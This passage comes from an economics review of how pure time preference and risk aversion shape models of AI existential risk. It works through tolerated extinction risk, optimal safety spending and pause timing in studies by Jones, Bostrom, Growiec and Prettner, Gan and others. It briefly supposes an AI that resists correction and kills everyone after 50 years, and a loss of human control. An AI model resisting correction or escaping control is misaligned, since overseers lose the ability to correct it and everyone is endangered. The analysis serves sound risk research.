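Growiec and Prettner conclude that the results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. In their calibration, however, raising η from 1 to 1.5 also makes a year of life 40 times as valuable. If a year of life stays worth six years of consumption, the same change reduces the tolerated risk from 59 to 16 percent, a large drop but far smaller than the 160-fold one in the paper. The paper's 0.28 percent figure therefore depends mostly on starting consumption relative to subsistence, and very little on ρ.

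Sixteen times subsistence is only a rough figure. If people can survive on about a dollar a day, Americans consume roughly a hundred times subsistence. A life-year is then worth 18 years of consumption, three times Jones's value, and the tolerated risk is 6 percent, still more than 20 times the figure in the paper.

The correction changes the advice on whether to build the technology. Growiec and Prettner cite leaders of AI companies who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. If the planner tolerates a risk of only 0.28 percent, anyone who believes even the 10 percent estimate should oppose building it. If the planner tolerates 16 percent, some estimates are below the limit and others above it, and the choice of ρ becomes important. When ρ is 0.5 percent, the survey median, the planner tolerates a risk of about 8 percent, which is below all of the estimates.

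### Extinction that comes later

Pure time preference has a much bigger effect when extinction would come decades after the takeover. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a ρ of 3 percent, wellbeing that far away has 0.28 percent of the weight of wellbeing today, so losing everything after year 196 is about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now.

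They also consider an AI that might resist correction and kill everyone after 50 years. If there is also a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, the tolerated chance of this is 1.2 percent at a ρ of 3 percent and less than 0.1 percent at a ρ of 0.2 percent. These figures depend on the very high value of a life-year. In the next table, η is still 1.5 and AI growth is still 30 percent, but a life-year is valued at six years of consumption and each danger is considered separately.

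| ρ | Tolerated chance of immediate extinction | Tolerated chance of extinction after 50 years | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 1,570 years after takeover |
| 1% | 12% | 19% | 214 years |
| 3% | 16% | 68% | 63 years |
| 5% | 16% | 100% | 38 years |

Raising ρ from 1 to 5 percent barely changes the chance of immediate extinction that the planner would tolerate. But at 5 percent, the planner would prefer 38 years of explosive growth followed by everyone's death to an endless future of ordinary growth. Someone born ten years after the takeover would die at 28 in exchange for a boom that mostly benefited people born earlier. This seems a strong reason not to discount deaths at a ρ of 3 or 5 percent, however well those rates describe how people save.

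The paper's last kind of danger grows with the economy. For example, pollution or new weapons might accumulate while an AI system with fixed goals does nothing about them. Growiec and Prettner make the yearly extinction risk proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth raises the risk by the same amount every year. In their preferred case, they find that the planner should never accept this growing risk. But if a life-year is worth six years of consumption, the planner would accept a yearly risk that starts at about 0.14 percent and reaches 0.9 percent after 50 years. Humanity would then have a 60 percent chance of dying out within a century. Here, correcting the value of a life-year makes the model more permissive than most people would want, because a ρ of 3 percent gives little weight to anyone living in the next century.

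### Paying to remove the risk

If nobody can stop AI, the planner can still pay to make it safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates what fraction of consumption people would give up in every future year to remove the danger completely. It does so only for an η of 1, on the grounds that a higher η would make the planner reject AI or pay almost everything. In that case, removing an immediate extinction risk of p is worth this fraction of consumption:

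1 − e^(−p(v + g/ρ))

With ρ at 3 percent and growth at 30 percent, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent risk. This share depends little on v, the disputed value of a life-year, since lowering v from the paper's 10.8 to 6 reduces it only to 80 percent. The share depends more on ρ. With v at 10.8, it is 81 percent when ρ is 5 percent and 98 percent when ρ is 1 percent.

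Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption forever would at first leave people with an eighth of what they consume today. But at 30 percent growth, consumption multiplies by eight in seven years, so people would follow the same path as before, seven years late. Percentages of consumption are therefore a poor guide to how much the planner is giving up when growth is this fast.

The choice of ρ matters far more when extinction is certain to come in 100 years. The planner would pay 92 percent of consumption to prevent it when ρ is 3 percent, but only 27 percent when ρ is 5 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety, because their planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption each year even to remove risks of about 1 percent. That conclusion is better supported than their 0.28 percent limit on tolerated risk, although it assumes that money can remove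 the whole danger.

### How much safety research to buy

Jones (2025) drops that assumption in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* The chapter starts from the 2020 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4 percent of its output, largely because people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of output a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

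In Jones's model, as set out in a January 2025 draft, AI either kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period or does no harm, and people can spend money during those ten years to reduce the risk. With no spending, the risk is 1 percent. Unlimited spending would halve it, and spending one year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Jones sets η at 2 and the annual discount factor at 0.99, which is a ρ of about 1 percent. He treats this as a conventional input and does not defend it on ethical grounds.

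People should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if they consumed it. If s is the fraction of output they spend, the condition is

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 0.99¹⁰ × 135 × (1 − s)²

The 0.005 is the half of the 1 percent extinction risk that spending can remove, and 6.93 measures how quickly spending removes it. The 135 is the value of the rest of a person's life, in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. Subtracting a quarter gives 135, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 when the danger arrives. The last term reflects how much more a dollar of consumption matters as safety spending leaves people with less. The solution is to spend 15.8 percent of output a year for ten years, which would reduce the extinction risk to about 0.67 percent.

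The discount rate enters this condition only through 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, so it lowers the benefit by less than a tenth. The years after the danger has passed add no further discounting, because Jones takes the value of remaining life directly from what people pay for safety today, which already reflects any impatience they feel about their own later years. Solving the same condition with other rates changes the answer little.

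| Yearly discount rate | Best spending on safety, share of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.9% |
| 1% (Jones) | 15.8% |
| 3% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 11.4% |

Halving the initial risk to 0.5 percent has a bigger effect than any of these changes, reducing the best spending to 8.3 percent. Halving the value of a life has the same effect, as would raising the discount rate from 1 to about 7.6 percent a year.

Explosive growth also makes little difference if the analyst treats it consistently. The draft keeps the value of life at today's level, which Jones calls conservative because AI might make later years better. With η at 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the wellbeing in a year of life by only about a fifth, and the best spending would rise to 18 percent. But suppose an analyst expected 10 percent growth and used the resulting Ramsey rate of 21 percent, but left the value of a life at $10 million.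 The discount factor over ten years would fall from 0.90 to 0.12, and the best spending on safety would appear to be zero.

When the draft varies several inputs at once in random combinations, the best level of spending averages more than 8 percent of output. In some cases the best level is zero, mostly because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. The published chapter concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations are given no weight. The uncertain part of the argument is whether safety research can usefully absorb that much money, and choosing a value for ρ would not settle that.

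### Counting only people alive today

Jones's result barely depends on ρ, partly because Jones gives no weight to people born later. Including them makes ρ matter much more. Suppose the population stays constant and every future year of life is worth what a year is worth to people now. Under Jones's condition, the best level of spending is then about 28 percent of output with a ρ of 1 percent, and about 52 percent with Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent. At the higher level, people would give up about half their income for ten years to reduce the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point.

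In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object to asking for sacrifices like this. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. Many voters also don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed.

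Their alternative is an ordinary cost-benefit analysis based on the interests of people alive today. They combine Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war) to get a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe might spare nearly half the world's population, they estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

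The choice of ρ matters little when the danger is this close. If the deaths are equally likely to occur at any time in the decade, a ρ of 1 percent lowers the value of preventing them by 5 percent, and a ρ of 3 percent lowers it by 14 percent. The choice of whose wellbeing to count matters much more. The undiscounted future wellbeing of people with 40 years left to live equals that of an endless succession of equally happy people discounted at 2.5 percent a year. Counting only people alive today therefore has roughly the effect of a high ρ, but without treating anyone's later years as less important than their earlier ones.

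This makes Shulman and Thornley's argument useful to people who disagree about longtermism. If a precaution is justified by its benefits to the present generation alone, giving weight to future generations can only strengthen the case for it, unless the precaution makes them worse off. A long pause might do that by leaving them poorer, but safety research that doesn't slow growth wouldn't.

### Investors' trillions

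The economist Justin Wolfers makes a looser version of the same comparison in his essay *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (28 September 2026). He considers the objection that safety rules could ruin the US economy's large bet on AI, and answers that Americans should become more comfortable with losing the bet. He argues that the investment amounts to only a year or two of economic growth, whereas the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI could run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

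The essay uses no discount rate and doesn't say when the quintillions would arrive, which matters a great deal for income. At 30 percent growth, US output would rise from about $30 trillion a year to a quintillion in 35 years. But with ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, an extra dollar that year is worth about a ten-millionth of a dollar today. Comparing wellbeing directly, as the last section did, gives a better idea of what the whole boom is worth. With an η of 2, permanent growth of 10 percent is worth 16.7 years of today's consumption per person, or about $230 trillion for the US population. With log utility, it is worth about $2.7 quadrillion.

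At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, and discounting them for 20 years at a ρ of 1 percent leaves $2.8 quadrillion. Wolfers is therefore right that a few trillion dollars of investors' money is small by comparison. If safety rules cost investors $2.8 trillion but did not otherwise slow growth, reducing the chance of extinction in 20 years by a tenth of a percentage point would justify them.

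## Discount rates in studies of how long to delay AI

Most of the studies in the last section compare building dangerous AI with never building it, or examine how much to spend on making it safe. A government considering a pause must also decide how long to wait. Waiting can make AI safer, but meanwhile people die of diseases that AI might have cured. In the most detailed study of how long to wait, a higher discount rate often favours a longer delay, although one might expect it to favour an early launch because impatient people want the benefits soon.

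### Launching now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be best for people alive today. He takes a person-affecting view that ignores anyone born later. He counts years of life instead of money, so his model has no consumption growth and no elasticity of marginal utility (η).

The average person in the model has 40 years left to live, which corresponds to a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent. A successful launch cuts the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, and keeps it there. Life expectancy is then 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with failure probability x raises life expectancy when

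(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

People should therefore accept any risk below 97 percent.

Pure time preference (ρ) changes this answer a great deal. With a yearly death rate m, the chance of being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and a year of life at that date has a weight of e^(−ρt). Adding up all future years gives 1/(m + ρ) discounted years of life. At a ρ of 3 percent, the 40 years become 18.2 and the 1,400 years become 32.6. A launch that would multiply life expectancy by 35 now less than doubles its discounted value, because the years after the first century make up under 5 percent of the total. Writing m₀ for the death rate before the launch and m₁ for the rate after it, the tolerated risk is

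(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ)

which is 44 percent at a ρ of 3 percent. It is 61 percent at 1.5 percent, and 32 percent at 5 percent. If AI could add only 20 years to people's lives, the tolerated risk would fall from 33 percent without discounting to 15 percent at a ρ of 3 percent.

Discounting also widens the gap between the risks that old and young people would accept. Without discounting, someone with ten years left would accept a risk of 99 percent and someone with 60 years left would accept 96 percent. At a ρ of 3 percent, these figures fall to 76 and 34 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

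He calls the 3 percent a medium rate and says only that decision-makers are sometimes supposed to care less about later events. He doesn't derive the figure from ethics or from evidence about behaviour. He does explain that ρ should leave out one reason people may prefer to have good things early, which is that they might die before the later ones arrive. The model already counts deaths separately, so including this reason in ρ would count the risk of death twice.

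### How long to wait for safer AI

In the next version of the model, safety research reduces the risk of a failed launch by a constant percentage every year. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + s)

where s is the speed of safety progress in continuous time. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, s is 10.5 percent. People should then launch when the risk reaches 18.6 percent if they don't discount, and 15.1 percent if ρ is 3 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, the best delay is 8.1 months without discounting and 2.6 years with it.

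The delay grows because discounting reduces the loss from dying before the launch more than the loss from a failed launch. Someone who dies of cancer while waiting for the launch loses centuries of extra life, but most of those years are so distant that they count for almost nothing at a 3 percent discount rate. People killed by a failed launch also lose the next few decades, which they would probably have had anyway and which still count heavily.

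The model has strange implications when safety progress is very slow. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes a thousandth of it each year, people who don't discount should launch at once, while people with a ρ of 3 percent should wait 142 years. At the model's death rate, 97 percent of them would be dead by then, so for people alive today this is hardly different from never launching.

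### When later life is much better

All this assumes that a year of life after the launch is as good as a year before it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives results for life being twice as good afterwards. The table shows the best delay when research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The undiscounted figures for the better life are new calculations from Bostrom's formula.

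| ρ | Risk now 20%, life equally good | Risk now 20%, life twice as good | Risk now 50%, life equally good | Risk now 50%, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 months | 6.4 months | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 1.7 years | none | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 2.6 years | none | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 3.8 years | none | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If life is equally good before and after, an impatient person doesn't mind the wait itself, because this year is as enjoyable as it would be after a launch. If life afterwards is twice as good, every year of waiting postpones something better, and impatient people object to that. Discounting shortens the best delay when the proportional improvement in life exceeds the drop in the death rate divided by the speed of safety progress:

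q₁/q₀ − 1 > (m₀ − m₁) / s

Here q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. With 10 percent safety progress, the effect reverses once life is at least 1.23 times as good. With 1 percent progress, life would have to be 3.4 times as good.

Whether wealth alone could make life 23 percent better depends on η. With η at 2, wealth can improve life by at most 17 percent in Jones's calibration, so discounting would still lengthen the delay. With log utility, being four times as rich would be enough to reverse that effect. Better health could reverse it at any value of η, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring youthful vigour as well as longer life.

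Another version of the model values each extra year less the more years a person already has. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now, even with $10,000 added. In Bostrom's medium case, with ρ at 3 percent, life twice as good and an initial risk of 20 percent, this curvature in the value of extra years raises the best delay from zero to 1.1 years. It describes attitudes to the length of life, so it is different from the η of the Ramsey rule and can't be estimated from studies of income and happiness.

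### When to pause, and whether a pause would end

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant speed. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have the finished system and can test it directly. In one scenario, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent a year for the following year, and then slows to 5 percent. If the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best delay is 1.3 years, which is when the two fast periods end. He therefore advises developers to build the system quickly and pause ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") before fully deploying it.

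The best length of pause also depends on mortality during it. If ordinary medicine had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400, few people would die during the pause, and the main reason not to wait would be impatience for a better life. A lower discount rate would then favour a longer pause. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a ρ of 3 percent and 14.9 years at 1.5 percent.

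These calculations use a constant discount rate, so people who choose a launch date have no reason to change it later unless they learn something new. But people often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the later future. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. A constant rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain the hesitation. A government with such preferences might postpone the launch every time the date arrived, although Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this.

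### Whose years count

Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected more to the person-affecting premise than to the arithmetic. One pointed out that people alive today also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, wishes that a count of healthy life-years leaves out. Another argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A third replied that falling birth rates suggest most people do care mainly about those already alive.

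Bostrom answered that he was not claiming the person-affecting view was correct. He regards it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He had also considered concern for relatives, and expected it to make little difference, because people who want an early launch for their grandparents' sake balance those who want a delay for their grandchildren's. But this answer covers only concern for living relatives, not a wish for humanity to continue.

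The results depend heavily on the premise, as a small change to the model shows. If later generations count equally and births keep the population constant, longer lives add no life-years in total, as in Jones's model with a constant population. People should then accept no risk if life after the launch is no better than before, compared with 44 percent in Bostrom's version at a ρ of 3 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, they should accept up to 50 percent in a choice between now and never.

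The choice of ρ also becomes far more important. With an initial risk of 20 percent, 10 percent safety progress and a life twice as good, the best delay at a ρ of 3 percent is 5.6 years if later generations count and zero if they don't. At Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent, it is 36 years if they count and five months if they don't. The critics are right that the premise largely determines the result, but anyone who rejects it still has to choose ρ.

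### When faster growth is a reason to go slower

Bostrom treats AI as something that humanity launches once. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman instead consider a technology that spreads through the economy sector by sector. They assume that it improves faster than the old technology but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back and suffer damage forever. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

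They assume that people are risk-neutral, so an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. This makes η zero in the Ramsey rule, so the growth term vanishes and the discount rate equals ρ. They set ρ to match a risk-free interest rate of 4 percent. Total welfare is finite only if ρ exceeds the growth rate of the new technology, so with this ρ the model can't be used for growth of 10 or 30 percent. Their examples use growth rates of 2 percent for the old technology and 2.6 or 3.8 percent for the new one.

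In these examples, society initially sees a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. By then the estimated chance of a disaster has fallen to about 3 percent with slower growth and 1.3 percent with faster growth.

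In this model, a better technology is adopted more slowly because any damage it does grows with its productivity, as it might if more capable AI also produced more effective disinformation. With η at zero and ρ at 4 percent, a permanent loss of this kind has a present value of 71 times its first-year size at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. Delay forgoes only the extra output of the years before adoption, because the model assumes that the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. The result therefore supports slow deployment more than a pause in development, which would also postpone the improvements.

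It also depends on η being zero, since growth raises the present value of a small proportional loss only if η is below 1. But the damage in these examples is large, ranging from one to five times a sector's output, and total consumption would be negative if a disaster struck after full adoption. A risk-neutral planner can value negative consumption, but isoelastic utility isn't defined for it. Acemoglu and Lensman leave risk aversion to later research and note that it could have a large effect.

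### Risk per year and risk per discovery

A pause might also increase the danger by keeping the world in a risky state for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish between risk that accumulates with time and risk that accumulates with progress. If simply possessing a certain technology is dangerous, each year spent at that level adds risk. The total is

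X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where δ(A) is the yearly chance of catastrophe at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances through that level. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). Faster progress means less time at each level and so a lower total, provided that the total is finite. If technology stops advancing at a level where some yearly risk remains, catastrophe is eventually certain.

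Other risks come from discovery itself, such as switching on a new AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress, going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total is unchanged. If the yearly risk rises with the square of the speed, going twice as fast quadruples the yearly risk and doubles the total. A slowdown is then valuable even if nobody uses the extra time for safety research.

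People who care mostly about the near future may want slower progress than people who care about humanity's long-run survival, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe. Suppose a dangerous period will start in 40 years and last 20 years, with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Doubling the speed of progress would make the period start in 20 years and last only ten, cutting the total risk from 18 to about 10 percent. If wellbeing stays constant and ρ is 0.1 percent, this reduces the expected loss from 17 to 9 percent of the value of the future. If ρ is 5 percent, it increases the loss from 1.6 to 2.8 percent, because the danger comes sooner, when wellbeing is discounted less.

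Impatience also affects how much people spend on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. A higher ρ makes the future less valuable and so weakens the reason to do so. Growth has the opposite effect, because richer people have more to lose and miss the sacrificed consumption less. They conclude that if policy responds optimally, faster progress will probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged, even under a planner who cares little about long-term survival.

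This conclusion could fail if safety improves independently of technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures tighten at a fixed pace, so faster technological progress outpaces them and makes certain a catastrophe that might otherwise have been avoided. Bostrom's model is similar, since the risk of a failed launch falls with time even if the technology does not advance. The two studies therefore differ mainly over whether AI safety depends on years of research or on further progress in AI itself, and less over discounting.

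A regulator may not know how quickly either kind of learning will happen. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns about a technology both by waiting and by expanding its use, and that takes more risk than society would like. They prove that a cap on the speed of expansion, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result. They say that waiting has a disadvantage because people are impatient, but their proof holds at any discount rate and they don't choose one. A government would have to choose a discount rate to put a number on the cap.

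### Pricing a pause in lost services

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan quantifies both the risk from AI and the cost of delay. The paper starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. At full speed, this advance carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control.

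Gan imagines a regulator who promises both a ceiling on the monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. One way to keep both promises is to spend a year putting all computing power into safety research and then develop AI along the original path, a year late. Computing power keeps growing, so by then development needs only an eighth of it instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get no computing power for 30 months.

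The plan keeps the risk of catastrophe under the ceiling only if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. At that productivity the risk falls to 8 percent, and at the full assumed productivity it falls to 2 percent. The cost is 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and 100 percent over two years.

Gan discounts services at 3 percent a year without explaining why. The rate makes little difference because the value of services grows fast. This value is proportional to the square root of the quantity and quality of services, which is equivalent to an η of 0.5 if people consume only services. Computing power doubles every six months, so the value doubles every year even if quality stays constant. Recalculating the five-year cost with Gan's formulas gives about 12 percent without discounting and 15 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent.

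The number of years counted matters far more than the discount rate. If computing power kept doubling for ten years, the same 30 months without services would reduce the total by less than half a percent. Over an endless future, the total would be infinite, because the value of services grows much faster than the 3 percent discount rate. Discounting normally limits how much later years add to the total, but here the five-year limit does most of that.

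Gan reports risk and services separately, without converting one into the other. He also doesn't multiply the services by the chance that people will still be in control to enjoy them. If a catastrophe ends all services, full speed delivers only about 27 percent of its five-year value on average, because most of the risk comes before most of the value. The slower plan delivers about 80 percent. At a 75 percent risk, customers therefore gain from the delay on average, even without counting the value of the lives saved.

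The missing conversion matters at lower risks. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, full speed would deliver about 90 percent of its five-year value and the slower plan at most 87 percent. Only the lives and later years that the delay protects could then justify it, and weighing them requires a value for a life-year and a choice of ρ.

### No study discounts deaths at the boom rate

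None of the studies in the table below discounts deaths at a rate that rises with economic growth. When they discount life or wellbeing, they use ρ, sometimes adjusted for births and deaths, and growth affects the calculation only by changing how well off people are. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest to treating a catastrophe as a money loss, because they measure all damage in goods, but their η is zero, so their discount rate has no growth term.

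Mistakenly adding a growth term to the discount rate in Bostrom's model would favour a longer pause. With an initial risk of 20 percent, safety progress of 10 percent and life equally good before and after AI, the best delay is 1.4 years if years of life are discounted at a ρ of 1 percent. Discounting them at the 21 percent Ramsey rate from the earlier examples would raise it to almost ten years. At that rate, the centuries of life that AI might add would count for almost nothing, while the next few years, which would be lost in a failed launch, would still count. In the earlier examples, which counted only deaths decades away, the same mistake made saving lives look almost worthless.

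The studies give few reasons for their values of ρ. Their values of η range from 0 to 3, and the choice of η affects most of the results more than the choice of ρ does.

| Study | ρ | η | Growth assumed | What is discounted | Reason given for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | 1%, net of births; also −0.45% | About 1 to 3 | 2% without AI, 10% or infinite consumption with it | Wellbeing | A baseline, lowered to give the future more weight |
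| Jones, on safety spending | About 1% | 2 | None in the value of life | Remaining lives of people alive today | Conventional |
| Growiec and Prettner, *The Economics of p(doom)* | 0.2 to 5%, preferably 3% | 0.7 to 2, preferably 1.5 | 1.75% without AI, 5 to 40% with it | Wellbeing | "Moderate" and in line with history |
| Bostrom | 0, 1.5, 3 or 5% | None for consumption | None; life after AI can be better | Healthy life-years of people alive today | Decision-makers sometimes have such a preference |
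| Acemoglu and Lensman | 4% | 0 | 2% without AI, 2.6 or 3.8% with it | Output minus damage | Matches a 4% risk-free interest rate |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | No value set | No value set | Faster or slower, no value set | Expected wellbeing | None |
| Gan | 3% | 0.5, implied by the square root | Value of services at least doubles yearly at full speed | AI services, not lives | None |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Any positive rate | No value set | None | Society's gains and losses from the technology | Impatience |
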